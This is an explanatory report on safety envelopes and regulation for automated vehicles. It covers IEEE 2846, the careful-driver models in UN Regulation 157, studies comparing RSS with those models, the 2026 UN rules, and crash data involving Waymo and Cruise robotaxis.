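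A second document, IEEE 3321, published in April 2025, helps manufacturers choose the values. It covers how to decide which scenario applies, update the assumptions as a scene develops, and find and check values for a given performance target. Manufacturers still set the target themselves. The IEEE working group's web page, *WG*, also states that neither document guarantees the safety of the whole system and that IEEE 2846 does not cover errors in perception and prediction.

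The working group has revised the standard once. According to IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026), an amendment called 2846a adds scenarios and road users. IEEE was selling the approved draft in May and planned to issue the final version over the summer.

The group has eight voting members: Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. Mobileye isn't a voting member but could be one of the four non-voting companies, which the report doesn't list. The standard probably took the form it did because companies with different safety methods can agree on a list of assumptions much more easily than on one company's formula.

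According to Mobileye, standard 0116-2019 of the China ITS Industry Alliance, on the safety of automated decision-making, uses RSS as the basis for its minimum safe distances, dangerous situations and proper responses. Because an industry alliance issued the standard, it does not bind manufacturers as a government regulation would. China's government has since prepared a national regulation, which its delegate at the UN described in January 2026 as based on the draft UN rules, with more detailed provisions added.

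### The careful driver in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, which dates from 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway without constant supervision, while a driver stays ready to take over. The first version limited these systems to 60 km/h, and a later one raised the limit to 130 km/h. Any car with such a system must conform to the regulation before it may use European motorways.

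The regulation includes a formula for cut-ins. When a slower vehicle is 30 centimetres inside the automated car's lane, and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the car must avoid a collision if

$$\text{TTC} > \frac{v_{rel}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35.$$

TTC is the time to collision in seconds, which is the gap divided by the closing speed $v_{rel}$ in m/s. The 6 is a braking rate of 6 m/s², and the 0.35 seconds allow time to perceive the danger and build up braking force. If the car is driving at 60 km/h and the other vehicle at 10 km/h, the limit is 1.5 seconds, or a gap of 21 metres. For any shorter gap, the car may be unable to avoid the crash, and the regulation then requires it only to make the crash less severe.

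The formula assumes that the other vehicle keeps its speed, whereas RSS allows for it braking to a standstill and for the car behind speeding up before responding. With a response time of 0.75 seconds and braking at 6 m/s² for both vehicles, RSS requires 43 metres in the same situation.

An annex to the regulation contains two models of a "competent and careful" human driver. A technical service, the body that tests a car for approval, can run these models in a simulator to decide whether such a driver could have prevented a particular crash. If so, the automated car should prevent it too.

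One model represents a driver who waits and then brakes hard. The driver ignores a vehicle in the next lane until it is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of that lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, and reaches a deceleration of 7.6 m/s² after another 0.6 seconds. If the time to collision is more than two seconds, the driver doesn't brake.

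The other is the fuzzy safety model, which brakes in proportion to the danger. Suppose a car has just moved in 30 metres ahead of another, and both are travelling at 20 m/s. The model calculates that comfortable braking would be enough at a gap of 57 metres, and that only the hardest braking would be enough at 22 metres. Thirty metres is about three-quarters of the way from the first gap to the second, so the model brakes at about three-quarters of its comfortable rate, or 2.3 m/s². RSS, with the values above, would require no braking at 30 metres, but at least 6 m/s² below 24 metres.

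### The same cut-ins under four models

Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, compared RSS with the cut-in formula and both driver models. They work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and developed the fuzzy model, so they were testing their own proposal against the alternatives.

One study tested driver models on the 99 most dangerous cut-ins from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Nobody crashed in any of them, so a model of a careful driver should classify all 99 as preventable. The study also ran the models on 243,897 pairs of vehicles that stayed in neighbouring lanes, where braking for the other vehicle was unnecessary.

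| Model | Cut-ins wrongly counted as unpreventable, of 99 | Needless braking, in 243,897 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Formula in Regulation 157 | 14 | 0 |
| Careful driver who brakes late | 9 | 3 |
| RSS | 0 | 786 |
| Fuzzy safety model | 0 | 15,782 |

The cut-in formula and the late-braking driver model do not respond to a vehicle until the danger is close. In the cases the models got wrong, the real drivers saw the other vehicle coming and slowed down early, so they never braked harder than 3 m/s². An automated car that only had to match these two models could crash in situations that ordinary drivers handle calmly.

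RSS and the fuzzy model avoid this mistake by reacting earlier, but they also react when no collision is coming. RSS braked in 0.3% of the pairs and the fuzzy model in 6.5%. The fuzzy model's braking was mostly gentle and resembled that of the recorded drivers. RSS braked hard every time, and in one case the car slowed by 25 m/s, which would alarm drivers behind it.

Some of that harshness comes from how Mattas and colleagues turned RSS into a driver model. Their version brakes at 6 m/s² or more whenever the other vehicle comes too close sideways and doesn't correct its course. The original rules require an evasive manoeuvre that ends the danger, and in the earlier example of the van, braking at 2 m/s² was enough. Mattas and colleagues also did not fit the parameter values to the recordings. They expect different values to change how hard RSS brakes, but not to stop it from switching between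 no braking and hard braking.

In a separate set of simulated cut-ins, the car crashed under RSS in some cases where it avoided a crash under the other three models. In these cases, a fast car approaches a much slower vehicle that is drifting slowly towards its lane. If the car does not brake, it passes before the other vehicle reaches the lane. Under RSS it brakes, and the other vehicle drifts into it. The fuzzy model first checks whether the car will pass in time.

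Mattas and colleagues also simulated a car in front braking suddenly. RSS failed in a few cases at very high speed, when the front car braked much harder than the 6 m/s² they had assumed. They point out that a higher assumed value would have prevented these crashes.

The highD recordings contain no crashes, and 99 cases is a small number. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested the two driver models on harder cases. They reconstructed 38 near-crashes from an American study that had recorded more than 3,000 volunteers. In each, a slower vehicle cut in abruptly and the driver behind had to brake suddenly. They replaced the driver's braking with each model's response. Without any reaction, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

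The late-braking driver crashed in three of those 24, although the real people had not crashed in any of them. He typically started to brake half a second later than they had. His fixed delay is the likely reason. He starts braking when a vehicle moving across at 1 m/s is 1.5 metres from the middle of its lane, but a vehicle moving at 1.8 m/s has gone 2.4 metres by then and is mostly in his lane. All three crashes involved vehicles that moved across quickly.

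The fuzzy model avoided every crash, but it usually braked earlier than the people had, by more than two seconds in five cases. Once, it braked for a vehicle that was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the late-braking driver isn't competent and careful, and that the fuzzy model seems too careful. A regulator that used too good a benchmark would blame automated cars for crashes that no person could have prevented.

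Two-thirds of these drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group drove about as safely as the average person or somewhat less so. That makes the late-braking driver's three crashes look worse. Olleja and colleagues did not test RSS. The Shanghai researchers replayed near-crash cut-ins with RSS but not with the UN models, so the highD study remains the direct comparison of RSS with those models.

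Waymo's benchmark replaces the fixed delay with one that depends on how quickly evidence builds up that another road user is doing something unexpected. Its simulated driver is unimpaired and always watching the conflict. Like people, it responds sooner to an abrupt cut-in than to a gradual one.

### The UN rules of 2026

Regulation 157 covers one kind of system on one kind of road. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for automated driving in general, from motorways to city streets, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules have two versions because the countries involved belong to two treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles under common rules, and Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries, such as the United States, that write the requirements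 into their own law.

Under both, an automated driving system must be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must show this in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. It must also run an audited safety management system, record data in the car, and report serious incidents after the cars go on sale.

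The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in March that the rules rely more on these duties than on fixed tests with pass marks (session reports in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The law firm Sidley makes the same point in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), contrasting the safety case with a single performance number.

So the careful driver in Regulation 157 remains a level of safety, but there is no settled way to measure it. In May 2026, the British government proposed that manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply this level, taking national differences into account. The proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), allows methods based on either a reference driver or behaviour. A manufacturer could probably use an RSS argument as a behaviour-based method, though the summary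 doesn't mention RSS.

The UN forum will consider a draft of the guidance in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). The rules themselves may also change. On 1 October, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a road safety organisation asked for clearer text on what happens when somebody switches the system off (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

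Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the same level, requiring the government to issue safety principles under which automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The European Union, China, Japan and the United States have endorsed the new UN rules, and the EU already applies Regulation 157 to lane-keeping systems.

### Why regulators did not choose a formula

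Mattas and colleagues describe two kinds of requirement a regulator could set. The first is a target accident rate, which is what politicians care about, but showing that a car meets it would take too many miles of driving, the problem that led Mobileye to turn to proof. The second is a set of situations in which the car must not crash, as in Regulation 157. An approval authority can check this easily, but the result is a poor guide to how many accidents the car will have on real roads.

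A regulator could also prescribe how the car must drive. Mattas and colleagues put RSS in this category and are wary of it, because fixed driving rules might exclude better designs and slow down traffic. Their objection applies to using RSS as instructions for the car. A regulator could instead run RSS in a simulator to decide which crashes are preventable, as they did, and let manufacturers choose how to avoid those crashes.

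The new rules cover a variety of vehicles and roads, which makes any single formula harder to use. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor at the University of Warwick, praises the regulation as "technology neutral and use-case agnostic" in the university's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). A safety case can also cover faulty sensors and software, which RSS and IEEE 2846 do not. Its weakness is that an authority has to judge a long argument written by the manufacturer, and two authorities may judge it differently.

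Mobileye tells regulators that RSS is open to inspection and that each country can adjust it, much as countries set their own speed limits. One country might demand longer distances, and another might prefer cars that fit in with local traffic. The comparison is only partly right, because RSS distances depend on how hard the car in front can brake, and a car can't look that up the way a driver reads a speed limit off a sign.

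Supporters of a formula can argue more strongly that the "careful driver" in Regulation 157, a late-braking model, is also a formula, with a reaction time, a braking rate and a threshold for sideways movement. Olleja and colleagues note that the regulation gives no reasons for these values. The model also crashed where people didn't, although its name suggests that it describes them.

RSS also needs common values more than other methods do, because each car relies on what the others will do. Suppose one manufacturer lets its cars brake at up to 8 m/s², while another assumes that the car in front never brakes harder than 6 m/s². At 20 m/s, the second manufacturer's car follows at 35 metres instead of 43. If the first car makes an emergency stop just as the second is accelerating, the second hits it at about 8 m/s. The car behind was too close by the first manufacturer's values, and the car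 in front braked unreasonably hard by the second's, so each company could show that its own car had obeyed RSS.

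## What crashes and traffic experience show about the assumptions

Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, account for most of the driverless crashes that US companies have reported. Neither is known to have run RSS or any other proven envelope. Waymo relies on a safety case and tests its cars against a simulated attentive driver. The two companies' crash records therefore can't show how well an envelope works, but they can be used to test what envelopes assume about other drivers, stopped vehicles and hidden people.

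### Crash rates against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with an estimate of those human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It bases the estimate on police reports and raises the figure for injury crashes because about a third of them go unreported.

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
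|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |

Mobileye estimated that a fleet could show that it matches human drivers on fatal accidents after about thirty million miles, and could show a thousandfold improvement after thirty billion. Waymo has driven nine times the first distance and less than a hundredth of the second. Its record is strong evidence that its cars have fewer serious crashes than the average driver, but it can't show that they meet Mobileye's target of a thousandfold improvement. The record also combines many versions of the software.

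The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. Its rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. No other company publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate such rates for the rest of the industry.

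Injury comparisons also favour cars that often drive empty. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (ADS stands for automated driving system), Jang (2026) found that 52% of driverless crashes in the federal reports happened with no passenger on board. Among the more serious crashes, somebody was injured in 28% of those with an automated car and 66% of those with human drivers. When the automated car had passengers, the figure rose to 44%, so empty cars explain about two-fifths of the gap. Having nobody on board to get hurt is a real benefit, but it isn't evidence of how well the car drives.

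### Hit from behind

If human drivers would have been in 169 front-to-rear injury crashes over the distance Waymo's cars have driven, they would have been in front in about half of them, or 85. Waymo's cars were in 88 such crashes. Automated cars rarely run into the vehicle ahead, so in most of the 88 another driver must have hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo's cars apparently almost never hit others from behind, but other drivers hit them about as often as they hit anyone else.

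A car that caused no junction crashes would still be in roughly half the usual number, because other drivers would go on causing theirs. Waymo's cars are in 96% fewer junction crashes than usual, so they must also avoid most of the crashes that other people would have caused. The RSS theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it applies only when all road users make their proper responses.

*Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) analysed 1,493 crashes between July 2021 and June 2025, using reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator. Cars without a safety driver were in 262 rear-end crashes and were the car in front in 256 of them. The automated car had already stopped in 78% of the cases where it was hit. Other vehicles or objects backed into driverless cars 163 times, while driverless cars backed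 into others five times. The automated car was standing still in about 60% of all crashes with the automation engaged.

In a typical report to NHTSA, a Waymo about to turn right stops for a pedestrian on a crossing, and a car drives into it from behind. The driver behind broke the assumption that he would keep his distance and brake in time, so he is responsible under RSS. An envelope could not have prevented the crash, because the stopped car had nothing to correct and RSS never requires a car to move forward out of somebody's way.

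A car can still make such crashes more likely by braking unexpectedly. NHTSA began investigating hard braking by Cruise's cars in December 2022, and Cruise later recalled its software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* for that recall acknowledges that unexpected braking may increase the risk of a collision with a close follower. Hard braking as a fallback carries the same risk whenever a false alarm triggers it.

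The federal data don't settle how much abrupt braking by automated cars contributes to rear-end crashes. Jang found that automated cars hit the vehicle ahead once for every eight times another vehicle hit them from behind, while the ratio for human drivers was one to one. If automated cars attract collisions by braking abruptly, the one-to-eight ratio makes them look safer than they are. Jang sees no sign of this, because 52% of the automated cars hit from behind were stationary, compared with 65% of the human-driven ones. But abrupt braking would also lower the share of stationary cars, because a car that brakes without warning may well still be moving when the follower hits it.

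Stopping has drawbacks in other kinds of crash too. In sideswipes between vehicles heading the same way, the automated car was stationary in 65% of cases and the human-driven car in 6%. Passenger pickups may be one reason, since about a quarter of the driverless cars that other vehicles sideswiped in Wiacek's figures were picking up passengers. Most of these contacts are probably minor. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour.

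Companies write the descriptions of their own crashes, which may bias the results. Jang used a language model to classify the descriptions and compared its answers with the recorded points of contact. The contact points showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way from the descriptions. Jang therefore calculated the ratio from the contact points. Wiacek's analysts used both kinds of information, so their count may slightly favor the automated cars.

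### The car that stopped and then moved

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian with a Nissan and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their reports into one sequence of events:

| Seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her | What happened |
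|---|---|
| 7.9 before | She starts to cross against her signal. The robotaxi is moving at 9 km/h. |
| 4.7 before | Having crossed the robotaxi's lane, she stops in the next one, blocked by oncoming traffic. |
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h. The robotaxi is driving at 28 km/h. |
| 0.8 before | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead of it. |
| 0.25 before | The robotaxi's software orders braking and steering. |
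| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h, and a front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 after | The robotaxi stops. |
| 1.83 after | It sets off to pull over and drags her along. |
| 8.8 after | It stops for good after about 6 metres, with a tyre on her leg. |

Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her", but Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had begun to brake when she entered its lane. Whether the car could have avoided her depends on how quickly one expects a car to react. From that speed and distance, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² has to begin within about 0.3 seconds to miss her. With the half-second response time of the RSS example, it would have hit her at about 19 km/h instead of 30.

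RSS assumes that a pedestrian can speed up only at a limited rate, but a person whom a car has just thrown exceeds any such limit. The passive safety rule for robots would probably have prevented this collision, but only because it allows for her turning back into the car's path. With the braking and response time just used, a car moving at 8 m/s would have to keep almost 13 metres from her, so it would have been braking while she still stood in the next lane. The same rule would make the car brake for almost everybody waiting at a kerb.

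The dragging came from a different failure. The robotaxi's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. The software also failed to detect that the car was already in the outermost lane because of an error in its map. Remote staff connected to the car only after it had started moving again.

Pulling over after a crash makes sense because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard to others. The goal-aware version of RSS treats pulling over as a maneuver to prove safe, but the proof depends on knowing where everyone is, and the Cruise car had lost track of the woman underneath it. With correct information, an envelope would have kept the car in place, because it requires some clearance before the car moves off and there was none. A shield that used the same list of objects as Cruise's planner would have allowed the car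 to move.

The dragging would not have happened if the car had stayed put. Exponent's report says that an alert human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. An engineer could add a rule that a car stays still after touching anything until a person has looked at the scene. The recall that followed covered 950 units of the software, and NHTSA's notice warns that movement after a crash can add injuries.

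Passive safety is a weak requirement even after the final stop, since a car standing on somebody's leg satisfies it by not moving. What the car should do next depends on the people around it, so neither braking nor pulling over is always correct.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because the company had not told officials about the dragging at a meeting the next morning. According to Cruise, it intended to let a video show what had happened, but connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. A regulator that relies on a manufacturer's safety case depends on the manufacturer to disclose such facts.

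### Stopped in the way

A robotaxi that stops in a junction or in front of an ambulance does not violate passive safety, and neither did the delivery robots that stopped beside police and paramedics. Koopman notes that Cruise and the city of San Francisco were already in dispute over cars that obstructed emergency crews and held up traffic. Hawkins (2026) reports in The Verge that a Waymo in Austin blocked an ambulance for about two minutes.

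RSS would not have helped either, because it does not require a car stuck in a junction to move. The rule suggested for robots at railway crossings, that they should enter only if they can get out the other side, would also suit cars at junctions. To make way for an ambulance, a car would also have to recognise one and know where to go.

Crash statistics contain almost none of this harm, because federal reports cover crashes and would not include an ambulance that arrives two minutes late. Waymo's figure for the reduction in serious injuries could therefore be accurate and still leave out some injuries that its cars make worse. Individual news reports are not enough to tell whether the number of such injuries is negligible, or whether human drivers block ambulances more often.

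### The child near the school

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle hit a child within two blocks of a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the child ran across the street towards the school from behind a double-parked SUV. Other children, a crossing guard and several more double-parked vehicles were nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries.

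Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports that police said the child had stepped into the road outside a crossing and away from the guard. Waymo wrote that the child had moved suddenly into the car's path and that the car had performed as planned. Five days after the collision, NHTSA opened an investigation into the intended behavior, asking whether the car had been cautious enough for a street near a school at that hour, whether it had kept to the speed limit, and how it had behaved after the impact.

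The dispute resembles the one between the two RSS rules for hidden pedestrians. The later rule lets a car assume that nobody hidden will step out, so if the police account is right, the car would not be at fault under that rule at any lawful speed. The earlier formula would have allowed a car passing one or two metres from the SUV to travel at only 5 to 9 km/h.

Quick reactions help little at such distances. A child running at 3 m/s covers 1.5 m in half a second, so a car with a half-second response time would reach the child before beginning to brake. The car's speed before anyone is visible matters more. The stricter formula would have limited the speed of any impact to about 2 m/s.

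NHTSA's document gives no speeds or distances, so readers can't tell from it whether the formula would have made a difference in this case. Waymo's wider record is favourable, with seven pedestrian injury crashes where human drivers would have had 93. But these figures combine adults with children, and people in plain view with people hidden behind cars, so we can't tell from them whether the cars are careful enough near schools, where they drive only a small part of their miles.

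American drivers have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, because a child may come out from in front of it. The law therefore already treats a hidden child as foreseeable there. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta. School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student* reports that Waymos in Austin were still passing buses illegally after several attempts to correct them. A safety envelope has to allow for a hidden child at every bus stop, and the vehicle also needs software that recognises a bus with its stop signal out.

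### Drivers who cut in closer

Engineers who take limits from recorded traffic assume that people will behave the same way around an automated car. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, tested this on recordings made by Waymo's cars. They compared 706 cases in which a driver cut in front of the Waymo car with 3,172 in which a driver cut in front of a nearby human-driven car.

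The median gap was 7.6 metres in front of a Waymo and 9.6 metres in front of a human driver. The difference remained among cases at similar speeds, with medians of 7.5 and 9.3 metres. However, 9% of gaps in front of the Waymo were under five metres, compared with 14% in front of human drivers.

These gaps can be compared with the ones RSS requires. The typical driver who cut in front of a Waymo was travelling at 52 km/h, about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo. With the values in the RSS example, he should have left 18 metres. If the car behind is assumed to brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4, the required gap falls to 6 metres and the typical cut-in is acceptable. Whether most of these drivers cut in recklessly under RSS therefore depends on the braking rate assumed.

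A car with the longer requirement would have to respond to most cut-ins. Waymo's cars mostly slowed gently, by a median of 2.4 km/h in the two seconds after a cut-in, compared with 1.4 km/h for human drivers in the same position.

Alhuraish and colleagues consider it likely that some drivers take advantage of Waymos' polite driving. Others may have learned that a Waymo brakes smoothly, and feel safe with less room. The recordings don't show which motive a driver had, or whether Waymos keep longer gaps than other cars and so give people more places to squeeze in. Over 90% of the drivers were at least as fast as the Waymo, so the gap was steady or already growing.

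The measurements need checking too. The study's table gives a median of 12.1 metres for the smallest distance during the whole lane change, but 7.6 metres for the distance at the moment of entry. The smallest distance can't be larger than the distance at entry, so at least one of the two figures must not match its definition.

Alhuraish and colleagues cite other studies with similar findings. In a field experiment by Soni and others, people accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when they interacted with an automated car. Two more studies found that people drove closer behind automated cars than behind human drivers. Close following matters more for safety than accepting smaller gaps, because a close follower is the driver most likely to hit a car that brakes suddenly.

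For pedestrians the argument is mainly theoretical. Adam Millard-Ball, also cited there, reasoned in 2018 that if cars always yield, pedestrians gain by always going first. This makes the vehicle slower and could leave a car at a busy crossing for a long time, but it does not make an envelope unsafe, since the rules for robots already allow for people walking straight at the vehicle.

How much people take advantage of an automated car seems to depend on how it drives. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) compared recordings of automated cars from Lyft and Waymo at junctions without traffic lights. Human drivers forced Lyft's cars to yield and brake hard more often than Waymo's. Waymo's cars had to brake about as much as human drivers do with each other, which the study attributes to a more human style of driving.

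### Making the cars more assertive

Waymo made its cars drive more assertively during 2025. By June they had begun to roll forward at crossings when a pedestrian had almost reached the other side, according to SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025), which drew on a San Francisco Chronicle report. Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, said in The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive". According to electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025), his reason was that cars that drive too passively disrupt traffic.

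The same reports describe illegal U-turns and cars that slow at stop signs without stopping. NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) also describes abrupt lane changes. Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian, told The Wall Street Journal that a Waymo started to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front, which surprised him.

An envelope might have allowed that. Suppose a stationary car can accelerate at 2 m/s², takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 4 m/s², and a pedestrian might turn back at 1.6 m/s. The passive margin is then 1.6 metres, so once the pedestrian was that far away, the car could set off and still stop before he reached it, even if he turned back at once. Even the cautious robot rules could therefore permit a start that unsettles the person in front of the car.

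Neither family of envelopes covers the U-turns and rolling stops, since both limit collisions and leave traffic law to other software. A car can run a stop sign on an empty street and still obey RSS. Running stop signs is risky because other people rely on them, and a pedestrian who expects the car to stop may step out sooner.

A software update can also change a whole fleet's behaviour overnight, while people may need months to notice. Schreiber had got used to Waymos that waited. RSS handles such changes only by limiting the speeds and accelerations that others may assume of the car. If the car stays within those limits, the proof holds, whether or not people feel safe. A person who steps out expecting the cars to behave as they did last month may not have broken any limit either.

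The crash figures so far show no sign that the change caused deaths or serious injuries. Hawkins gives Waymo's reduction in serious crashes as 92% over its first 170 million miles, and the company now gives 95% over 271 million, so the added miles did not lower the average reduction. But the whole record contains only three such crashes, so a moderate increase would not be visible. To detect one, researchers would need Waymo's minor crashes and near misses from before and after the update, street by street, and the company's published totals combine the two periods.
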